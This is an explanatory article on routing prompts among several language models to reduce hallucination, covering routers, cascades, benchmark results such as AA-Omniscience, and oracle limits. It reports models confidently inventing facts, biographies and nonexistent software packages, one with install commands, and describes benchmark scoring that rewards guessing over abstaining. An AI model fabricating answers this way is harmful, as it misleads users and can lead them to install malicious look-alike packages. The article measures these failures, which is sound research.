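# Prompt routing across language models and its effect on hallucination

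## What prompt routing is and why it might reduce hallucination

Prompt routing means choosing which of several language models should answer each prompt. Models often reply differently to the same prompt, and sometimes only some of the replies are false. In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) gave about thirty models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the replies against his own life. He is a software engineering researcher and not a public figure, so the models had little published material to draw on. He counted at least nine false statements in the reply from xAI's Grok 4, including awards he never won and the wrong doctoral supervisor, and none in the reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replied that no widely recognised figure has that name. Monperrus accepts that this is true but classes the reply as a different kind of failure because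 it contained no biography.

If a program had sent this prompt to Claude instead of Grok, the reader would have seen nine fewer false statements. Such a program is called a router. It picks one model for each prompt from a model pool, the set of models available to it. One biography is no evidence of which model is more reliable in general, and it is hard to see what in the prompt's four words would have led a router to choose Claude.

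Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of the field, write the router's task as a maximisation. For a prompt $q$, the router picks the model

$$R(q) = \arg\max_{M} \; s(q, M) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_M(q) \le B,$$

where $s(q,M)$ scores how well model $M$ does on the prompt, $C_M(q)$ is the cost of using it, and $B$ is the budget. A common variant drops the hard limit's monopoly and subtracts a multiple of the cost from the score, so that a small gain in quality cannot justify a large bill. For hallucination, nearly everything depends on $s$. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, then an invented date and an honest "I don't know" count the same, and the router has no reason to prefer the model that admits ignorance.

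A router can be judged against two reference points. The first is the single best model, which is the model in the pool with the highest average score, used for every prompt. The second is the oracle, an imaginary router that always picks a model that is right, if any is. Suppose a pool holds two models and a test has ten questions. Model A answers questions 1 to 7 correctly, and model B answers questions 4 to 9 correctly. The single best model is A, with seven right. The oracle gets nine right, because it sends questions 8 and 9 to B. A real router usually scores between the two, though one that chooses badly can do worse than the single best model.

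Neither model can answer question 10, but the choice between them may still matter, because A might invent an answer where B abstains. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or says the model does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a test built around questions that models should not answer directly. Its automatic grader is also instructed to count replies that point out a fault in the question, but not direct answers without caveats. Studies differ on hedged guesses ("I'm not sure, but maybe 1981"). *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups them with refusals, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) counts a reply as an abstention only if the model makes no guess. Abstention figures from different studies may therefore not be directly comparable.

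### Three ways to use several models

The simplest routers choose a model before any answer is generated. The router reads the prompt, estimates how well each model would answer, and calls one of them. It might identify the subject and call a model specialized in it, or estimate the difficulty and call a model capable enough to handle it. Only one model generates an answer, which keeps delay and cost low. However, the router must choose based on the prompt alone, and it doesn't change its choice after seeing the answer.

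In a cascade, one model, usually a cheap one, answers the prompt, and a separate check scores the answer. If the score is high enough, the user receives the answer; otherwise, the prompt goes to another model. Passing it to a stronger and usually more expensive model is called escalation. FrugalGPT, a well-known cascade, learns both the order of the models and the scorer used to decide when to stop. A cascade has more evidence than a router because it can check an actual answer, but each failed attempt on a hard prompt adds cost and delay. Conventional cascades also follow a fixed order, so they cannot freely choose the next model. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) contrasts this limit with that of one-shot routers, which can choose freely but cannot revise their choice. Some hybrids can do both, and according to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), many systems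 use a classifier for the initial choice and a threshold rule for escalation. The literature often calls cascades "post-generation routing", so a paper with "routing" in its title may be about either arrangement.

Finally, a system can send the prompt to several models and select or merge their answers. This costs the most, since every model runs on every prompt, but it shows whether the models agree. Varangot-Reille and colleagues exclude such systems from their definition of routing because they prioritize performance over cost. They still belong in a comparison of effects on hallucination, since disagreement may be a sign that at least one answer is a guess.

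All three arrangements differ from a mixture-of-experts model, which is a single network with a gate that selects which of its subnetworks process the input. The gate is trained together with the rest of the network.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, given as fact, that is false or unsupported by the supplied source. These two criteria have separate histories and can conflict. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call it correct.

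In the older sense, a hallucination is output that the source text does not support, so even a true statement can count. The idea began in machine translation, with output unrelated to the text being translated, and later spread to summarisation. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, a summary in which the company exceeds them contains a hallucination. The newer sense covers output that is false about the world. A model that is given no document and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature has hallucinated, because Jon Fosse won. Liu and colleagues reconcile the two senses by asking test designers to specify, for every test, what counts as true and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Their own rule is somewhat narrower than the one used in summarisation, because they classify a claim that nobody can evaluate against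 the reference as unknown, not as a hallucination.

The distinction matters for routing because recalling an obscure prizewinner and sticking to a supplied article are different skills, and the same model may not be best at both.

Reasoning errors are a third category. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) includes logical inconsistency among its types of hallucination, with the example of a model that answers 50 for 5+5×5. The distinction between reasoning errors and factual errors is not perfectly sharp, since "the result is 50" is also a false statement. But the model there had all the information it needed and reasoned badly, whereas in the Nobel case it either lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it. Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from errors that can occur even when a model's picture of the world is correct. Much routing research uses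 mathematics and coding problems, and better results on those show improved correctness but provide little evidence about whether a model will stop inventing biographies.

Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, because a firm falsehood doesn't warn the reader the way "I don't know" does. Of the 91 papers on text hallucination they audited, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

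They also divide confident errors into two kinds by testing whether rewording the prompt, without adding hints, can get the right answer from the same model. They call the error a semantic illusion if any rewording works and a confabulation if none does. They did not design the test for routers, but it suggests when routing might help. If rewording works, a second model may be an unnecessary expense, since the first could already have supplied the answer. If no rewording works, the first model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it, and another model might have it.

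### Why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the most developed explanation of hallucination. One part covers how models first learn, and the other covers how developers grade them.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their argument runs through an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge of validity: look up the probability it assigns to a statement and call the statement valid if the probability exceeds a threshold. They prove that the errors the model makes as a writer are tied to the errors it makes as a judge,

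$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are wrong, and err$_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the judge's error rate on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to make small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is small too. If the birthday wasn't in the training data, the model has no pattern from which to work it out, so err$_{\text{iiv}}$ is high and err must be high as well.

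A freshly pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Other errors arise because the model is badly suited to the task, as when a model that reads text in multi-letter chunks has to count letters.

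Later training ought to teach a model to decline when it is unsure, and to some degree it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining failures on how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that declines has none. Under this scoring, declining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for it. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

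They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$, a model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only when $p - (1-p)L > 0$, that is, when $p > L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

The same arithmetic applies to routers. In a hypothetical group of 100 prompts, model A answers 30 correctly and 70 incorrectly, while model B answers 25 correctly, answers 15 incorrectly and declines 60. A router that maximises accuracy sends the whole group to A. If the router instead subtracts the number of errors from the number of correct answers, A scores −40 and B scores +10, so it sends the prompts to B. Routing can therefore raise both accuracy and the wrong-answer rate, which is the share of all questions answered incorrectly.

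The two parts of the explanation are not equally well supported. The account of pretraining is a theorem, though about idealised facts. The account of scoring is a plausible argument about incentives that is hard to test from outside a laboratory. When the same group added an experiment, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), they changed the instructions to finished models and did not retrain any under new scoring. They also point out that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would not be very useful.

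### The proposal and what it requires

If hallucinations come from facts that are rare in training data, models trained on different text may fail on different facts. And if developers tune their models differently, some will decline to answer where others guess. A router might exploit both differences by sending each prompt to a model that can answer it correctly or, failing that, to one that will decline. Routing was not originally meant to reduce hallucination. Varangot-Reille and colleagues note that most routers aim to find the most cost-effective model, which in practice often means sending easy prompts to cheaper models. A router can meet that goal by saving money without losing accuracy, even if it prevents no false answers.

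For routing to reduce hallucination, three conditions must hold.

For routing to reduce hallucination, the models must fail on different prompts, and they do not always do so. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different expansion, so no choice among the three would have helped.

The router must also be able to predict this difference, either before the models answer or at least from their answers. Suppose the best single model makes false statements on 200 of 1,000 prompts. A second model would avoid them on 80 of those 200 but make false statements on 100 of the other 800. A perfect router would send the second model the 80 but none of the 100, cutting the number of prompts that get false statements from 200 to 120. A router that sent it 50 of the 80 and 30 of the 100 would cut the number only to 180. A router that sent it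 equal numbers from the two groups would not cut the number at all, however different the two models were.

The benefit of acting on the difference must also outweigh the drawbacks. Routing adds expense and delay, so it has to compare well with buying a better single model. It can also withhold correct answers. Sending every prompt to the model that declines most often can lower a system's wrong-answer rate, but users then miss many answers that another model in the pool would have got right.

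## How hallucination differs between models and between prompts

A fair comparison of models has to count both the false statements they make and the correct answers they withhold. The AA-Omniscience benchmark allows this because its graders record abstentions separately from errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs the benchmark and adds new models as they come out.

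### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The team had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then removed any that were ambiguous or that current models found too easy. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, such as what the heating value of coal coke is in million Btu per short ton.

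Models answer without documents, web search or other tools. The prompt includes instructions to give just the answer, and to make it clear if the model doesn't know it or needs more context, because that is better than getting it wrong. Another language model then compares the reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. In a question about coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8, so "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

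If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and any other response scores zero. This is Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring rule with the penalty $L$ set to 1, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The wrong-answer rate is the accuracy (in percentage points) minus the net score.

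Accuracy on this test measures only correctness, but the wrong answers are close to hallucinations in the full sense, because the model could have declined to answer and instead made a false statement without hedging. Some wrong answers are not really inventions, however. For example, the grader marks "1.5" as incorrect if the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a program. The grader is more lenient with hedged guesses. If a reply disclaims knowledge of who proposed a certain thought experiment but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader records no attempt, although the reply would not count as an abstention under OpenAI's definition.

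A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong has a net score of zero, and so does one that declines them all. In the first round of results, a model that declined every question would have placed fourth out of 36.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

In those first results, from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and Grok 4 to 64%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but the best net score, 4.8. Its hallucination rate was 48%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the benchmark. Only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, had a net score above zero.

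Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

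As of early November 2026, a different model leads on each of the three measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1's wrong-answer rate is its accuracy minus its net score, or 68 − 46 = 22%. It failed to answer 32% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. Carbon has a published hallucination rate of 11% and a published net score of 54. If its accuracy is $x$, then $x - 0.11(1-x) = 0.54$, which gives an accuracy of about 59% and a wrong-answer rate of about 5%. Argon's accuracy must be below 50%, since otherwise its very low hallucination rate would have put it among the top three on net score.

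The table shows outcomes per 100 questions. Several entries are calculated from rounded figures, so they may be off by about a point, and a row may not add up to exactly 100. "Neither" covers abstentions and partially correct answers.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 0 |
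| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

The hallucination rate differs from the chance that an answer is false, so a model with a low rate can still give mostly false answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model in November 2025, 26%, but it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. More than half of GPT-5's answers were also false. Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, but it got so few questions right that most of its answers were still wrong.

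The rate can also jump when the number of false answers barely changes. In the last months of version 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, against 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 67.2%, so wrong answers went from only about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, and the net score stayed level. The hallucination rate rose more because it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't get right. When accuracy is high, there are few such questions, so a few extra wrong answers raise the rate sharply.

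The counts of right and wrong answers are more useful for choosing between models. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer subtracts $L$ points, Fable scores $68 - 22L$ and Carbon scores $59 - 5L$, so they tie when $L$ is about 0.53. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the test might lower the penalty to 0.5, which would nearly equalize the two scores. Someone looking up drug doses would presumably set the penalty well above 1 and choose Carbon, while someone who checks every answer anyway might choose Fable. This choice depends on the user rather than the individual prompt, so it can be made once, without a router.

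Some of these scores come from more than one model. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 "default fallback". When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had fallen back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. The score therefore reflects both models' answers, and Fable 5 alone might have done better or worse.

### Differences between subjects

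An overall ranking can hide differences between subjects that a router could use fairly easily. In the November 2025 results, models from three laboratories led the six domains. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that people who need factual knowledge should choose a model based on their particular use rather than its general performance.

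The case for routing by subject is weaker than this list suggests, because a lead can be too small to matter or can be due to chance. Six domains share 6,000 questions, so the average domain has 1,000. For a model with Claude 4.1 Opus's overall rates of right and wrong answers, the standard error of the net score on 1,000 questions is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.36 + 0.31 - 0.05^2}{1000}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

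The best overall score was only 4.8, so a lead of two or three points in one domain would be weak evidence that a model specialises in it. A different set of 1,000 law questions could easily move a model's score by that much. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times and got almost identical scores, which shows that the models behave consistently on the same questions, but not that the same model would lead on new ones. Telling specialisation from luck requires a statistical test, which is discussed later with commercial routers.

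A model can also lead a domain such as law in net score for two reasons. It may answer more legal questions correctly than other models, or it may answer no more of them correctly but decline more often when its confidence is low. A router designed to increase correct answers should use only the first kind of lead, while one designed to reduce false statements can use both.

### Hallucination against a supplied source

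AA-Omniscience gives models no documents, so it does not test the separate skill of sticking to a source. Artificial Analysis also runs document-based benchmarks, but not all of them are designed to catch unsupported statements. In GDP.pdf, for example, models answer questions about long professional documents. According to Artificial Analysis, the judge receives the answer and one grading criterion at a time, but not the document. It could therefore miss an invented detail that no criterion covers.

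In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of 120 legal tasks across 24 practice areas, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the task's source documents. Work with a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. MLCR-AA has a similar check for answers based on long medical records. An answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. This check is narrower, because an answer could pass with a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts.

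The headline scores on both tests combine faithfulness with completeness. A model may score badly on the legal tasks because it invented a clause or because it missed one, so its rank there does not measure how often it invents things. The ranks also cannot establish whether the models that hallucinate least from memory are the most faithful to documents. There is reason to expect differences, because declining to answer is safe when a model cannot remember a fact but is a failure when the answer is in the document. A router's designer would benefit from measuring the models separately on prompts with and without a supplied source.

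### The same requests given to 17 models

An average score for each model does not show which prompts it failed on. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) also report how many models failed on the same prompt, which is closer to the information a router needs. They tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy. Some asked for an algorithm that would violate a theorem, and others asked the model to use a software package that did not exist. The correct response was usually to point out the problem.

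They call a fault an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing what it relies on. If no such repair is possible, as when the program relies on a package that was never published, they call the fault a hallucination. This distinction makes their results more relevant here than those of most coding benchmarks, where a failed test might indicate either a bug or a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

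The models hallucinated in 54% of their replies to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. The remaining 15% were sound in other ways, such as correcting a misspelled package name and using the real package. Dasu and colleagues call the 54% a hallucination rate, but it is a share of all replies to these requests, so it is more comparable to the wrong-answer rate on AA-Omniscience than to that benchmark's hallucination rate. They also count as hallucinations replies that include a warning that a package may not exist but still use it in code. These replies made up 19% of the hallucinations. Kim and colleagues would presumably exclude them, because they use the word only for confident errors.

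Hallucination rates varied widely between models, from 23% of the impossible requests for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. Size helped only partly, since DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on 53% of the requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder, with 32 billion, did so on 37%.

Refusing more often did not seem to make models less useful on ordinary work. Dasu and colleagues also wrote 91 solvable versions of the requests, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. Only one of the 1,547 replies to these was a wrongful refusal. However, MiniMax-M3 gave no answer on 28 of the 361 prompts, solvable ones included, because it used up its entire output allowance on reasoning.

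The differences between prompts were larger still. Of the 270 impossible requests, 11 led all 17 models to hallucinate, 33 (including those 11) led at least 16 models to hallucinate, and only 10 led none to. Dasu and colleagues estimate that differences between prompts explain 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explain 15%.

Models hallucinated on 94% of requests for correctly spelled JavaScript packages that did not exist, but on only 14% of requests with a misspelled package name. One such request for a nonexistent package was for "dotenv-vault-lite", supposedly a tool for loading settings from a file. Sixteen of the 17 models treated it as real, and DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied installation commands, configuration options and a security tip. This is dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, then wait for someone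 to install it.

Dasu and colleagues wrote all 270 requests to be impossible, so these percentages are not estimates of how often models hallucinate in everyday programming. The study also did not test the leading closed models.

### Three kinds of variation

A hallucination may have to do with the model, with the prompt, or with the particular combination of the two. Let $h_{mq}$ be the probability that model $m$ hallucinates on prompt $q$. It can be written as

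$$h_{mq} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_q + \gamma_{mq}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and prompts, and $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ is above or below that average across all prompts. $\beta_q$ is how much harder or easier prompt $q$ is for the models as a group. $\gamma_{mq}$ is how much better or worse model $m$ does on prompt $q$ than would be expected from its overall performance and the prompt's difficulty.

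A router compares models on one prompt at a time. Since $\mu$ and $\beta_q$ are the same for every model it could pick, only $\alpha_m + \gamma_{mq}$ affects the choice.

If one model is better on every kind of prompt, it makes sense to use it for everything, even if its lead varies. In the code experiment, models with at most 7 billion parameters hallucinated on 84% of theoretically impossible requests, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. For requests involving packages and other things that merely did not exist, the figures were 88% and 61%. The gap shrank from 52 points to 27, but the larger models were better as a group in both cases. Even if a router could distinguish the two types of request, sending either type to the smaller group would make sense only to save money.

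The tendency to guess may depend largely on the model rather than the prompt. Dasu and colleagues found that models that hallucinated more on impossible requests also tended to hallucinate more on solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64 across models. They take this as evidence of a general disposition to fabricate. If they are right, using one model that admits ignorance for every prompt could provide much of the benefit of such models.

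If no model in the pool can answer a prompt correctly, choosing among them helps only when one declines while the others guess, since choosing that model prevents a false answer. Otherwise, the system should decline or look the answer up. For a request that names a software package, a program can check whether the name appears in the public registry. A router might recognise such requests and send them to the registry check, but the benefit would come from the check, not from picking a better model.

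That leaves the differences that change from prompt to prompt, the $\gamma_{mq}$ term. These are the only ones that give a router an advantage over the single best model, and they have to be large enough to reverse the order of the models. Suppose model A is better than model B on average. Switching to B on prompt $q$ reduces the chance of a hallucination only if

$$\gamma_{Aq} - \gamma_{Bq} > \alpha_B - \alpha_A.$$

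On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong-answer rate is about 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. A router meant only to minimize false answers should therefore choose Fable only for questions where it is less likely than Carbon to answer wrongly, which means the difference between their rates must shift from the average by more than 17 points in Fable's favor.

A reversal can also be too small for routing to help much. In the code experiment, two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, had the same overall hallucination rate, 46%. The larger model hallucinated less on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%), while the smaller one hallucinated less on things that did not exist (79% against 80%). Sending each type of request to the better model would improve on always using the larger one by only one percentage point, on requests involving things that did not exist.

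The total amount of useful variation is harder to estimate. In the code experiment, the prompt and the model together account for 49% of the variance, and the remaining 51% comes from their combination and from chance. A router could exploit at most that 51%, and probably less. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the data cannot separate a model's lasting strengths from accidents of wording. Wording does seem to matter, since requests presented as work on internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language. If a model avoided a mistake only because of how a request was phrased, a router that learned to prefer that model would not get the same benefit when the phrasing changed.

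Still, choosing a different model for each request could in principle have reduced hallucination. For 259 of the 270 requests, at least one model did not hallucinate. An oracle that always picked such a model when possible would have had a hallucination rate of 4%, against 23% for MiniMax-M3. But the oracle chooses after seeing all 17 replies, and some of its successes may be luck.

Published rankings don't contain enough information to do the same calculation for the leading models. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and Carbon about 59%. If Fable correctly answers every question that Carbon does, adding Carbon to the pool would not produce any more correct answers, though it might replace some wrong answers with abstentions. If they rarely miss the same questions, the two together could answer nearly all of them. Both cases are consistent with the averages.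 Telling them apart requires each model's results on each question, which can be used to calculate the error correlation and the all-wrong rate.

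## How far one model can cover another's errors

A router can correct one model's mistake only if another model in the pool gets the same question right. Its best possible result therefore depends on the share of questions that every model gets wrong. This share is the all-wrong rate, written β (unrelated to the prompt effect $\beta_q$ in the previous section).

### The ceiling on accuracy

Take any system that returns an answer written by one of its models, such as a router, a cascade or a vote. If every model is wrong on a question, the system is wrong too, whichever answer it returns. This happens on a share β of questions, so

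$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta.$$

The oracle reaches this limit by definition. If the single best model has accuracy $a$, the oracle's gain over it is

$$(1-\beta) - a = (1-a) - \beta,$$

which is the single best model's error rate minus β. In the ten-question example from the first section, the best model was wrong on three questions and both models were wrong on one, so the oracle gained two.

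Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this limit to language models and credits the idea to Ludmila Kuncheva, who described the same oracle for older kinds of classifier. Chen also warns that a small β means the ceiling is high, not that routing is useless. If β is 3%, routing can add at most one percentage point when the best model scores 96%, but up to 27 when it scores 70%.

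The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer, for instance by merging parts of several replies or looking up the fact. The limit also depends on which answers the system can choose from. A model that fails once may succeed on a second try, so sampling several answers from each model can lower β.

### An example with two models

For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and error correlation ρ, the share of questions on which both fail is

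$$\beta = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each model is wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the oracle scores 91%. If ρ is 0.5, both fail on 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%, and the oracle scores 80.5%.

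A router's choice affects accuracy only on questions that exactly one model answers correctly. At ρ = 0.5, these are 21% of all questions. Both models are right on another 59.5%, where either choice works. If the router picks the right model on 60% of the questions where its choice matters, it scores 59.5 + 0.6 × 21 = 72.1%, compared with 70% for either model alone. This gain of 2.1 points is a fifth of the oracle's 10.5-point gain.

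| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Oracle's accuracy | Accuracy of a router that is right on 60% of the choices that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 42% | 91% | 74.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 21% | 80.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 25.8% | 8.4% | 74.2% | 70.8% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 70% |

The router's task is much harder if one model is clearly better. Suppose model A is still wrong on 30% of questions, but B is wrong on 50%, and ρ is again 0.5. Only A is right on 23.5% of questions, and only B is right on 3.5%. Always choosing A is therefore correct on 87% of the questions that only one model gets right, and a router has to beat that to be worth using. The earlier router, which chose correctly on 60% of such questions, would now answer about 63% of all questions correctly, seven points worse than A alone.

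### Why correlation between pairs is not enough

The error rates and ρ determine β for two models, but not for three or more. Chen proves this with an example that can be written as four questions put to two pools of three models.

| Question | Models that fail in pool X | Models that fail in pool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

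In both pools, each model fails on two of the four questions, and each pair of models fails together on one. This is the overlap expected from independent errors, so ρ is zero for every pair. In pool X, at least one model answers each question correctly, so the oracle scores 100%, but in pool Y it scores only 75%. Comparing the models two at a time cannot reveal this difference.

Real pools may resemble Y in one respect, which is that some questions defeat every model. Chen represents this with a simple formula. If a share π of questions defeats every model, and each of $m$ models fails independently on the rest with probability $\alpha_0$, then

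$$\beta = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{m}.$$

With π at 5% and $\alpha_0$ at 20%, β is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and 5.0% for ten. Adding more models after the first few barely lowers β.

A standard statistical model that uses only average error rates and pairwise correlations misses this floor, because its prediction for β falls towards zero as the pool grows. On a set of mathematics problems, it predicted that all 67 of Chen's models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, but they did so on 5.2%, about 2.5 times as many (90% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4). The 2.1% comes from the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely the models' underlying tendencies to fail are related. Chen first used the ordinary correlation between right and wrong marks, which inflated the ratio to 32. Grading every model on the same questions and counting how often they all fail is easier and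 safer than predicting the rate from correlations.

### How often every model fails

Chen did this count for several tests in June 2026, with up to 67 models from 21 providers. The models ranged from leading ones of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to small open-weight ones. MATH-500 and MATH-Hard contain competition math problems, MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

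| Test | Answer format | Models | All wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| MATH-Hard | open | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple choice | 15 | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.1–6.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | open | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Programming contests | open | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |

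The counts are small, so the intervals are wide, but they can still rule out large gains before anyone builds a router. On MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6% and the oracle scored 94.8%, a gain of 11.2 points. The lower end of the interval for β is 3.0%, so on similar questions a system that selects among the 67 models' answers is unlikely to beat the best model by more than 13.4 points. Actual routers may fall well short of that limit, since the four that Chen tried on a different set of questions achieved little or none of the oracle's gain.

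The two GPQA-Diamond rows show how much the answer format matters. Chen removed the answer options and had a panel of five language models grade the free responses. Among the models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and there were now questions that no model could answer. The count was 3 out of 79 if one judge's approval was enough to mark an answer correct, and 19 if all five judges had to approve. The pools also differ in size, and a pool of 52 models has more chances to include a right answer than one of 18, so format may not account for the whole difference.

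Guessing probably explains much of the oracle's gain on multiple-choice questions. If 18 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is $0.75^{18}$, or about 0.6%. With 52 models, it is about 3 in 10 million. The oracle counts lucky guesses as correct answers, but a router cannot predict from the prompt which model will be lucky. The oracle's gain on the multiple-choice version of GPQA-Diamond, from 84.6% to 100%, therefore probably overstates how well the models cover one another's errors.

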